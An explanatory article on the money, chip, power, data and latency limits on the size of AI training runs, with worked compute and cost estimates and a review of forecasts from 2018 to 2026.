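# Economic and technical limits on the size of AI training runs

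## How money and physical supply limit a training run

A training run is the computation that turns data into an AI model. For a language model, the data are mostly text, which software splits into tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. The model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which the run adjusts step by step until the model predicts the next token well. Thousands of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), share the arithmetic in data centres that supply power and cooling.

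Training with more computation has generally produced better models, so developers have kept enlarging their runs. In a 2024 analysis of how far runs could grow by 2030, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated that the computation used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. Growth at that rate eventually meets economic and technical limits. The economic limit is the money available to pay for a run. The technical limit is the supply of chips, electricity, data and links between machines when the run starts, which a larger budget can't increase at that point.

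### Measuring a run

The unit of size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total FLOP that go into training one model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts only the final version of the model, so experiments and abandoned attempts come on top. Chips have a speed, in FLOP per second, and in 2022 Sevilla, Heim and colleagues gave a simple way to get from the speed of the chips to the size of the run:

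training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the fraction of its chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50%, according to Epoch AI's notes on its estimation method.

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a good worked example. Far larger runs have followed it, but Meta published an unusually full account. The run used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days, by Epoch's figures. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed at 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, or roughly 1e15 (a 1 with 15 zeros). Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a utilisation of 38 to 43%. Seventy-two days are 6.2 million seconds, so:

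16,000 × 1e15 × 0.40 × 6.2 million ≈ 4e25 FLOP

A second method estimates training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, without any information about the hardware. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to correct the parameters, takes about four more, for a total of about six. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six gives 3.8e25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports.

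Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, which would be 78 days on 16,384 chips. Performing 3.8e25 FLOP in that many chip-hours implies an average utilisation of only 35%. Interruptions probably explain most of the gap between that average and 41%. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch and put the effective training time at just over 90%, which would reduce an average utilisation of 41% to about 37%.

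With the same 16,000 chips, Meta could have made the run about nine times as large, near 4e26 FLOP. Training for nine months instead of 72 days would have increased the compute by a factor of about 3.8, and raising utilisation to the top of the usual range would have added another quarter. Using an 8-bit format would have doubled the H100s' speed, if the model tolerated the lower precision. A developer can make each of these gains only once or a few times. Further growth requires more chips or better ones, which are subject to both the economic and the technical limit.

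### Two prices for the same run

An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2024, so buying the chips for Llama 3.1 405B cost about $480 million up front. A whole cluster costs more because it also needs servers and a network. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the price of a bare chip by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. If $30,000 bought only the bare chip, the cluster would have cost about $970 million.

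Meta did not throw the chips away after 72 days. The amortised cost of a run is the share of the hardware's price that corresponds to the part of its useful life that the run takes. Cottier and colleagues let hardware lose value at the rate at which newer chips outdo it in speed per dollar, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip is then worth 72% of its price after one year. Over a short run the loss is nearly proportional to time:

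amortised cost ≈ value at start × years of training × 0.14 × ln 10

The last two factors multiply to 0.32, so this method charges hardware about as if it lasted three years. Seventy-two days are 0.2 years, and the run used up a little over 6% of the value of its chips, or about $30 million of the $480 million. (This takes the chips as new when training began.)

The up-front and amortised prices differ by a factor of sixteen. For OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimate $800 million up front and $40 million amortised, a factor of twenty. Across their sample, the gap is one to two orders of magnitude. The gap narrows for longer runs because they use up more of the hardware's value. A nine-month run would use up between a fifth and a quarter of it, so the up-front price would be four or five times the amortised price.

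These two figures are easy to confuse because people call both "the cost" of a model. The amortised figure also depends on the cluster having other profitable work after the run ends. If demand collapses, the owner is left with hardware that nobody needs, and the run has in effect cost far more than $30 million.

### The two tests behind the economic limit

The economic limit is the largest training run that a developer can finance and expects to be worth its cost.

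One limit on a training run is whether the developer can raise the up-front cost of the hardware, which has to be in place before the model earns anything. The developer can rent hardware instead, but then a cloud company has to raise the capital, and it charges for doing so. Cottier and colleagues' cost estimates based on public rental prices were on average twice as high as those based on amortised purchase prices, though they think large developers get better terms than the public.

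The other test is whether the expected return exceeds the amortised cost of the run plus the cost of everything else that went into the model. For GPT-4, hardware for all development, including experiments, cost about $90 million, more than double the amount for the final run. That excludes research staff pay. A profit-seeking developer would stop short of the break-even size, at the point where enlarging the run further adds more to costs than to revenue. Nobody knows that point in advance, because it depends on what the future model will be able to do and what customers will pay for it.

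Expected return and available cash can set very different limits on a training run. A start-up may have good reason to expect a profit and still fail to raise $480 million, while a company with large reserves can pay for a run that will never earn back its cost. Beliefs about automation can widen the gap. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argued that capturing even a fraction of that sum would justify investing trillions of dollars in AI able to substitute for them. Someone who accepts that premise will expect almost any run to earn back its cost, so the ability to raise cash becomes the economic limit. Epoch left open whether investors would accept the premise.

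The same sum of money also buys more FLOP each year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) attributes the roughly fourfold yearly growth of the largest runs to increases of about 1.5 times a year in computing per dollar and about 2.5 times a year in investment. At those rates, a developer with a flat budget could still enlarge its runs by half every year, but keeping to the fourfold trend would require a budget that more than doubles annually.

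### Four ceilings on supply

The power, chips, data and communication speeds available by a given date each cap the size of a training run, whatever the budget. The technical limit is the lowest of these four caps.

An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts including the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, so Meta's 16,000 chips needed a site with 27 megawatts (MW). A site's power supply therefore limits how many FLOP it can do in a given time. A 100 MW site can run about 59,000 H100s, which could do 1.5e26 FLOP in 72 days. At the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch gives for data centres, 27 MW for the whole run cost about $4 million, under 1% of the price of the chips. Electricity is limited less by its price than by capacity, meaning power stations, lines and transformers that can carry the load at one place and time. This equipment must also handle sudden changes in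 load. When all of Meta's chips paused or restarted together, the data centre's load swung by tens of megawatts.

The number of chips available for a training run depends on how many manufacturers have made, how many of those the developer can get in competition with others, and how many it reserves for serving existing users. Failures are also frequent in large clusters. Of the 466 interruptions in Meta's training run, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and a single faulty chip could force the entire job to restart. With ten times as many chips and the same failure rate per chip, an unexpected interruption would occur about every 19 minutes. Meta's software handled nearly all of the interruptions automatically, so failures reduced the amount of useful work the cluster did but did not limit its size.

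Data limit a run because a larger model needs more text to make good use of its parameters. Compute-optimal training divides a given amount of compute between model size and data to produce the best model. The best-known estimate, DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla result, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Meta's experiments pointed to about 40. At either ratio, parameters grow in proportion to tokens. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows with the square of the data, and ten times the text supports a run with a hundred times the compute.

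Communication delay matters because training is partly sequential. The chips process a batch of tokens, combine their results and update the parameters before starting the next batch. For Llama 3, Meta raised the batch size in steps from 4 million to 16 million tokens, which works out at roughly 1.15 million consecutive updates of a little over five seconds each. Adding chips shortens each update only until communication between them takes up most of the time. Larger batches reduce the number of updates needed, but with sharply diminishing returns beyond the critical batch size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* shows a mild form of the problem. When Meta doubled its chips from 8,192 to 16,384 and kept the batch size the same, each group of chips had less to do per update, and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%.

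### The joint rule

A run can go ahead only if it passes every one of these tests, so the largest feasible run is the smaller of the two limits:

largest feasible run = min(economic limit, technical limit)

The binding constraint is the one a developer reaches first, and relaxing any other does not allow a larger run. If Meta had had its $480 million but a site with only 14 MW, it could have powered about 8,000 chips, and the run would have reached only 2e25 FLOP in the same 72 days. Meta could then have doubled the run by doubling the power, but not by doubling the budget.

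For much of the field's history, the supply of hardware would have allowed far larger training runs than almost anyone would have paid for. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition model that drew wide attention to neural networks, in five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards. Many more such cards existed, and Epoch AI has since simulated distributed training to estimate how large a run the hardware of 2012 could have supported with a far bigger budget. In 2025 Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* forecast that if the trend continues to 2030, it will take hundreds of billions of dollars and gigawatts of power.

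### How each limit shifts the other

The minimum rule is a simplification because the economic and technical limits are not independent. A developer approaching a technical limit competes with others for the same chips and sites, which raises prices. If a shortage had doubled the price of an H100, Meta's $480 million would have bought 8,000 of them and half the compute. Meta's economic limit, measured in FLOP, would have fallen even though it had the same amount of money to spend.

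Epoch's projection of chip supply accounts for this effect. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, forecast that demand for AI servers would grow by 50% a year. Epoch assumed that TSMC would keep raising its prices and margins, so it projected that the number of chips would grow by only about 35% a year. The remaining growth in spending, about 11% a year, pays for higher prices.

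High prices also give manufacturers and utilities a reason to build, though this effect takes longer. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a 2026 data page, shows the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Purchases on that scale have plainly enlarged supply, but the largest runs have grown faster, at fourfold a year. Longer training and lower precision could account for some of that difference, but without them the largest run's share of new chips would have to grow by a factor of 1.6 each year if both rates persisted, which cannot continue for long.

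Electricity is the clearest example of the exchange between money and supply. A gas power station costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon dioxide. Meta could have built 27 MW of its own for $24 million to $68 million, compared with the $480 million cost of its chips. Epoch AI estimated that developers who funded all their own power stations, including fuel and operation, would add about 20% to their hardware costs. The figure would rise to 40% by 2030 because chips improve faster in speed per dollar (doubling every two years) than in speed per watt (every three), so each dollar of hardware draws more power. Even at 40%, anyone who could afford the chips could also afford the power for most runs. The obstacle is the lead time, the time between deciding on an investment and having it in use.

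For this reason, any estimate of a technical limit must state the date it applies to. The supply available for a run next year depends mostly on what companies decided to build several years ago, when they had to guess at today's demand. The technical limit is nearly fixed over one year, but over five years it depends a good deal on how much investors are willing to spend, which makes it harder to distinguish from the economic limit.

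### What money can and cannot move

Even when supply is fixed, a rich developer can buy a larger share of it. Apple took around 90% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2023, and Epoch thought it plausible that Nvidia could outbid Apple and others for such capacity, given the profit on AI chips. Data centres have less scope to outbid other users for electricity, because public commissions oversee the prices of American utilities.

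Enlarging the supply itself takes very different lengths of time. The figures below are Epoch's from 2024, mostly for the United States.

| What has to change | Time required |
|---|---|
| Chip packaging at TSMC | Planned capacity more than doubled during 2024 |
| Gas or solar power stations | Under 2 years to build, with permits extra |
| Electrical transformers | Up to 2 years for delivery |
| Connection of new power stations to the grid | About 5 years in the queue |
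| Nuclear power stations | 6 to 8 years worldwide, about 14 for the latest American one |
| Transmission lines | About 10 years |
| Travel time of signals in optical fibre | No investment shortens it |

Epoch AI judged that a developer could obtain much more power than utilities were forecasting if it planned three to five years ahead. This seems right for power stations beside a data centre but doubtful for anything that needs a new transmission line. If a line takes ten years to build, work on it must have begun by 2020 for it to supply a run in 2030.

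Money can only partly relax the limits that data and delay place on a training run. Developers cannot buy more existing text than people have written, and the stock on the web grows slowly. They can, however, license private archives, as OpenAI has done with several publishers, or use one model to write training data for the next. Epoch roughly estimated that using model-written text would double the compute for a run, since generating the data would take about as much compute as training on it. If the method works at scale, which was uncertain in 2024, developers can make up for a shortage of data by spending more, and the shortage becomes an economic limit instead of a technical one.

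Developers can reduce communication delays by buying better switches and more direct connections between chips, but they cannot make signals travel faster than light does in fibre, about 200,000 kilometres a second. At that speed, a signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel an 11,000-kilometre loop through the main American data centre regions. Synchronising one update takes two trips round the loop, so a training run spread across it can make at most nine updates a second. Llama 3.1 405B made about one update every five seconds, well below this limit.

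## 2018 to 2022: forecasts that money would run out first

Limits such as the speed of light in fibre seemed remote in 2018, when the hardware for a record run cost a few million dollars. Forecasters worried that money would run out first, because the compute used in the largest runs appeared to be growing about tenfold a year, faster than any budget can grow for long.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

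The growth rate came from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 analysis that most later writers call "AI and Compute". OpenAI's researchers estimated the training compute of well-known systems since 2012. They counted the operations where a paper fully described its network, and otherwise estimated from the chips used, usually assuming 33% utilisation. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in October 2017, had used about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet five years earlier. The researchers said their estimates were accurate only to within a factor of two or three, but over 18 doublings an error of that size changes the doubling time by only a few tenths of a month.

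Chips had improved, but most of the growth came from using more of them at once. Until 2014 most of these systems trained on between one and eight GPUs, and by 2016 the large ones used up to a hundred. OpenAI expected cost to end this growth eventually, though not soon. It believed the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also owned much larger fleets of chips for serving users, and could use some of those chips for training.

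### Carey's ceilings and Garfinkel's doubt

Two months later Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out when the trend would hit the largest budget anyone could give to one project. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including experiments. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure in OpenAI's original wording, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves. At that rate compute grows tenfold in just under a year. The price of computing was falling much more slowly, by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years, so Carey calculated that the cost of a record project would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (His footnotes contain a slip: they use the 0.97 years that a tenfold rise takes as if it were the number of tenfold rises per year. Correcting it shortens his periods by 7 or 8%.)

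Carey set the ceiling for private companies at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. The trend would reach that ceiling in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The American government could perhaps spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it had once spent on the Manhattan Project, which the trend would reach in five to six years. New hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add only three or four years. Carey presented all these estimates as upper bounds, since the trend could stop earlier if AI research proved less useful than people hoped.

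In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (revised February 2019), Ben Garfinkel drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. He argued that if compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would end sooner. He noted that people in other fields treat fast-rising research costs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry about spending ever more to discover new drugs at a steady rate.

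*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, disputed the first step of Garfinkel's argument. It suggested that AI systems might already be more capable than observers had recognised, in which case compute had improved them more than Garfinkel allowed. Probably nobody could have settled this in 2019.

### Ceilings as a share of GDP

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020), a draft report on when AI might transform the economy, used its own spending forecast instead of extending OpenAI's trend. Cotra assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. After that, spending could grow only as fast as GDP. This ceiling, too, was based on comparisons with past megaprojects. On these assumptions, the most expensive run would reach 1% of American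 GDP in the early 2040s.

Her projected spending rises steeply before 2025 and much more slowly afterwards. Lambda, a cloud company, estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost $4.6 million to train. Spending would have to almost triple every year to grow from that to $1 billion in five years.

Lennart Heim, who led work on compute at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of one run could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s, as Meyer (2024) reported in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. Epoch AI's figures from the time imply the same date. Costs were tripling each year, and at that rate GPT-4's amortised $40 million would grow to $21 trillion in twelve years. Heim did not expect anyone to pay that, and told Meyer that even for 1% of GDP "the capabilities need to be quite good".

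*Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (Epoch AI, 2023) shows how much the forecast date depends on a judgement about whether cost growth will slow. Simple extrapolation had the cost of the most expensive run reaching 1% of GDP, then $233 billion, in 2032. An adjusted forecast, which assumed slower growth from a higher starting cost in 2025, moved the date to 2040, with a 90% range from 2033 to 2062.

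### The date when one run would cost US GDP

Lohn and Musser (2022) made the most explicit calculation in *AI and Compute*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used OpenAI's title and its 3.4-month doubling time, and measured runs in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 1e15 FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP.

For the price, they took Google's rental rate for its TPU v3, a chip for AI. At full speed the chip needed 57 hours to do one petaFLOPS-day, which cost about $450. They deliberately assumed 100% utilisation so as not to exaggerate costs. The trendline predicted a run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days at the end of 2021, which would cost a little more than $450 million. From there:

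projected cost ≈ $450 million × 2^(months after December 2021 ÷ 3.4)

The projected cost of a training run passes $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility (an American fusion laboratory), in October 2022. In May 2023 it passes $13.25 billion, the cost of the search for the Higgs boson. Lohn and Musser assume that US GDP grows 3% a year from its 2019 level, reaching about $26 trillion in mid-2026. Going from $450 million to $26 trillion takes just under 16 doublings, or 54 months, so by June 2026 one run would cost as much as a year of US GDP.

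Next they let computing become cheaper. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the crossing moved to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. The delay is short because the trendline doubles compute about 14 times in four years, while the price halves once. For the same reason, a tenfold error in the starting cost would move the date by only 11 months, so the result depends mainly on the trendline's doubling time.

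Lohn and Musser argued that the trend had to break within two or three years because continuing it would require such absurd sums. They said it had perhaps broken already, since GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days rather than the 20,000 projected by the trendline.

### Chip supply and congestion

Lohn and Musser estimated chip supply from the 75 million or so GPUs that Nvidia was selling each year. Data centres brought in 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so they assumed that data centres also bought 37% of the units, or 28 million. Nvidia had about 80% of the data centre market, which brought the total for all manufacturers to 35 million chips a year. They assumed that each chip lasted three years and sustained 163 trillion FLOP per second. On the trendline, a single run would occupy every data centre chip in the world for three years by December 2025, six months before the cost of a run reached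 GDP.

Data centre chips cost far more than gaming cards, so their share of revenue overstates their share of units, as Lohn and Musser acknowledged in a footnote. Their hypothetical fleet would have matched about 17 million H100s, or 11 times the largest data centre listed on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026. But a tenfold error in the number of chips changes the forecast date by only about a year.

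A more serious weakness is that they held the yearly supply of processors constant. One reader of *On AI and Compute* objected in 2019 that manufacturers would build more factories if somebody would pay for a huge number of processors. This happened after a delay. By Epoch AI's measurements, the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after which growth slowed to its current rate.

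The other technical limit was congestion among processors. In earlier systems, every chip held a full copy of the model and worked on its own slice of the data. By 2021 the largest models no longer fitted on one chip. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, needed 280 GPUs for each copy. Developers spread each copy's layers over 35 servers and split each layer among eight GPUs. They trained eight copies side by side. Every split adds results that one chip must send to another before work can continue. Lohn and Musser called the resulting congestion arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread the work over many more chips.

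The experts gave no number for this limit, so it can't be tested the way the other two can. The eight copies of Megatron-Turing NLG occupied 2,240 GPUs. Less than three years later, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on seven times as many, at about 40% utilisation. Developers evidently had more room to scale up than the experts thought, and researchers calculated how much only later, in work on latency.

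### What happened to compute and spending

The trend broke earlier than Carey's ceilings required. GPT-3 came 31 months after AlphaGo Zero and used only about twice as much compute. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have doubled nine times in that period. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and used about 2e25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. That is about 230,000 petaFLOPS-days, whereas the CSET trendline had reached roughly 20 million by then.

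Even so, GPT-4 used 64 times the compute of GPT-3, a growth rate of 4.4 times a year. Epoch AI found a similar rate across frontier models, 4 to 5 times a year, which its director Jaime Sevilla discussed in episode 37 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The newer figures on Epoch AI's trends page are 5 times a year for the compute of frontier language models since 2020 and 3.5 times a year for training costs.

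Some of the apparent slowdown comes from how growth was measured. Epoch AI noted that AlphaGo Zero used an exceptional amount of compute for its time, which makes later record runs look less extreme. A trend that ends at such an outlier will overstate growth. In 2022, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues covered many more systems and found that training compute had doubled roughly every six months since the early 2010s.

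### Which assumptions failed

Carey assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing on trend until they reached a budget ceiling. That trend would have put the cost of the largest project of mid-2020 at $200 million to $500 million. GPT-3 cost around $5 million, so growth had slowed while spending was still thousands of times below his ceiling for companies. His upper bounds still hold, but they could not be used to predict how spending would change below them.

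The $20 billion ceiling has proved less accurate. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Chips with that capacity would cost $45 billion at the 2024 price of $30,000 per H100, and perhaps half that at 2026 prices. A private company has therefore probably spent more than $20 billion on one cluster, though it can use the cluster for many runs. Carey had estimated what a company could spend from an existing research budget, but *On AI and Compute* noted in 2019 that Amazon and Google were already increasing theirs.

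Garfinkel expected slower progress and disappointment, barring major changes. He wrongly inferred an early stall from an unsustainable growth rate. Growth instead settled at a lower rate that investors were still willing to fund. His point about falling returns is harder to judge, but if returns fell, they did not fall enough to stop developers from more than tripling their spending each year.

Lohn and Musser's price estimates held up well. At their $450 per petaFLOPS-day, GPT-4 would have cost $104 million to train, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has put the cost at "more than" $100 million. They underestimated how quickly chips would get cheaper, since Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, but by their own calculations this would delay the limit on spending by only months. They were also right that the trend of training compute doubling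 every 3.4 months was ending.

They wrongly expected progress to rely on better algorithms and specialised applications, with more modest increases in compute, and advised governments to put talent ahead of computing budgets. The same paper's forecast for GPT-4 was much better. It estimated that a hypothetical version with a hundred times the parameters of GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. The real GPT-4 took about half the compute and half the money, with far fewer parameters.

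They also thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as the Higgs search had cost. But in August 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, another AI developer, suggested that a $10 billion model might appear by 2025. Epoch's cost trend implies a date about two years later, but his suggestion shows how much developers' ambitions had grown in 18 months.

Cotra's near-term figure was the most accurate of the group. If spending grows 3.5 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million, it passes $1 billion in late 2025, almost exactly when she predicted. No evidence so far supports her assumption that spending would then double only every two years, although a trend fitted to data since 2020 would be slow to show such a change. Heim's projection has not failed, because its date is still in the future and his growth rate was realistic.

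### What exponential cost still implies

The forecasters were right that an exponentially growing cost soon exceeds any fixed ceiling, and that raising the ceiling delays this only briefly. If costs grow 3.5 times a year, a budget ten times larger lasts less than two years longer. The table below applies the growth rate since 2020 to the old ceilings, starting from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023.

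| Ceiling on the cost of one run | Earlier projections | At 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, one company's research budget in 2018 | Carey: 2022 to early 2023 | Early 2028 |
| 1% of US GDP | Carey: 2023 to 2024; Epoch AI: 2032 or 2040; Cotra: early 2040s | 2030 |
| All of US GDP | Lohn and Musser: June 2026; Heim: mid-2030s | About 2034 |

The slower growth rate postpones Lohn and Musser's crossing by less than eight years. These dates are for the amortised cost. If the up-front price stays about twenty times as high, as it was for GPT-4, it reaches each ceiling more than two years earlier.

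Later writers have restated the argument with the slower rate. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, wrote that costs rose from $1,000 in 2017 to nearly $200 million in 2024. This exaggerates the trend, because the 2017 figure can't refer to a record run when AlphaGo Zero cost millions that year. Bruegel's economic argument, that fixed costs this large pay off only if a developer can sell the model very widely, does not depend on that figure. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, states the same condition explicitly and estimates that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

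## 2022 to 2024: what a run costs and how long it should last

Every date in the last column of that table is calculated from the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 as the cost of training GPT-4. To find out how fast costs were rising, they also estimated the cost of training 40 other models that had ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. In 2022, other researchers at Epoch AI had argued that beyond a certain length of run, a developer gains more by starting later with better chips and methods than by training for extra months.

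### Pricing 41 runs by the chip-hour

The cost calculation starts from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours of training. Dividing a model's training compute by the speed each chip achieves gives this number, even if the developer hasn't disclosed the cluster's size or the run's length. Cottier and colleagues then applied their depreciation rate, about a third of a chip's value a year.

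They collected 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 types of chip. Google does not sell its TPUs, so they estimated a price of about $5,000 a chip by taking the geometric mean of a low figure (what a TPU might cost to make) and a high one (the price of an equally fast GPU). For electricity, they assumed that GPU servers draw 75% of their rated power on average, added 10 to 25% for cooling and power distribution, and used the average industrial price.

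On average, chips made up 44% of the cost of a run, other server parts 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. The cost of frontier runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices gave nearly the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year. Excluding models trained on TPUs, whose prices are the least certain, raised the estimate to about 3 a year.

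Other samples also showed faster growth. In 2023 Epoch AI found that costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.1 times, across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. The title of Cottier and Rahman (2024), *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, implies 2.8 times a year. These differences shift the forecasts by about a year. If costs grow from GPT-4's level at 2.4 times a year, the most expensive run passes $1 billion in late 2026. At 2.8 times it does so in spring 2026, and at 3.5 times, the rate on Epoch's trends page, in late 2025.

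The estimates for single models are much rougher. For a model trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues thought the true cost could be 0.3 to 4 times their figure, which for GPT-4 means $12 million to $160 million. They could check only two models against reported costs. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, whereas the amortised estimate was $700,000. BLOOM, a publicly funded model of similar size, seems to have cost about $1.2 million, also somewhat more than the amortised estimate. The method may therefore underestimate costs. If so, the largest runs would reach a billion dollars sooner than projected, but an error that affects all models equally would not change the growth rate.

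The method also leaves out buildings, purchased data and interest on loans. The cost of buildings, at least, is substantial. Servers account for only 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Cottier and colleagues counted only the network and electricity from the other 40%.

### Staff and experiments

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49% of the total, hardware 47 to 64%, and energy 2 to 6%. Excluding the shares, staff pay was 19 to 33%. Cottier and colleagues had to guess how much each person worked on each model. For three of the four, they assumed that a typical contributor listed on the paper spent a fifth of their time on it.

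Staff accounted for nearly the same share of development cost for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, although the number of listed contributors grew from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. If staff and hardware costs keep growing together, the return on a model has to cover roughly one and a half to two times its hardware cost.

To include experiments and failed attempts, Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. Later evidence suggests that the multiple is considerably higher. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to final runs. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong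 Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs made up 12.3% of Z.ai's research compute spending and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Total research compute at the three companies therefore cost about four to ten times as much as the final runs.

The two sets of ratios measure slightly different things. A company's total includes basic research and models it never releases. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so their share of actual FLOP is smaller than their share of spending. The company's total is still more useful for estimating the economic limit, because revenue from the models it releases has to cover all of it.

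Denain and Wu also point out that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can copy the first company's result for a fraction of the cost. For this reason, they expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, so the evidence from three companies is inconclusive.

### The billion-dollar run

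Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone gives a range of roughly $560 million to $2.3 billion. In April 2024, Dario Amodei said that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. That did not happen at OpenAI, which spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs of all its models combined.

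The best later test is Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours, eight times as many as Llama 3.1 405B used. Renting that many hours at about $2 each would have cost $490 million. A second calculation, which added the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of electricity, gave the same total. Both calculations use the same estimate of chip-hours, which Epoch inferred from xAI's often vague public statements, so their agreement doesn't show that this estimate is right.

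The 2.4-fold trend predicts a cost of only about $310 million for a run released in July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, costs grew by a factor of 2.9 a year, at the top of the trend's confidence interval, but the highest known cost then barely rose. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts Epoch's data and shows that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. Measured to that date, costs only about doubled each year, which is at the bottom of the interval. A billion-dollar run by January 2027 would cost about twice as much as the most expensive known run.

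A billion-dollar training run may already have taken place. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset size or training time for several of their largest models, which makes it hard for outsiders to estimate what those models cost. Developers can afford such a run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that pays for serving users, but a billion-dollar run would take only about a tenth of one quarter's spending. The forecast therefore looks about right, though perhaps nobody outside the companies will be able to confirm it.

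### Why a longer run can yield less

A developer with a fixed budget can increase training compute by running its cluster for longer. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out when this stops being worthwhile. They imagined a developer who has to finish a model by a given date and chooses when to buy the chips and start training. Waiting shortens the run but gets the developer better chips for the same money, and perhaps better algorithms and a larger budget.

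Suppose that these improvements together multiply the compute a developer can get by e^g each year. A run of length L that ends at time T starts at T − L, so the cluster's speed is proportional to e^(g(T − L)). It trains at that speed for a time L. Since T is fixed, e^(gT) is a constant and drops out:

training compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

The first factor rises with the length of the run, and the second falls because a longer run has to start with older technology. The derivative with respect to L is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is positive for short runs, negative for long ones, and zero at the best length:

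L = 1/g

If progress multiplies compute by four each year, g is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39, and the best length is 0.72 years, about 8.7 months. (When g includes better algorithms, "compute" means effective compute, which counts an algorithm that needs half the operations as a doubling.)

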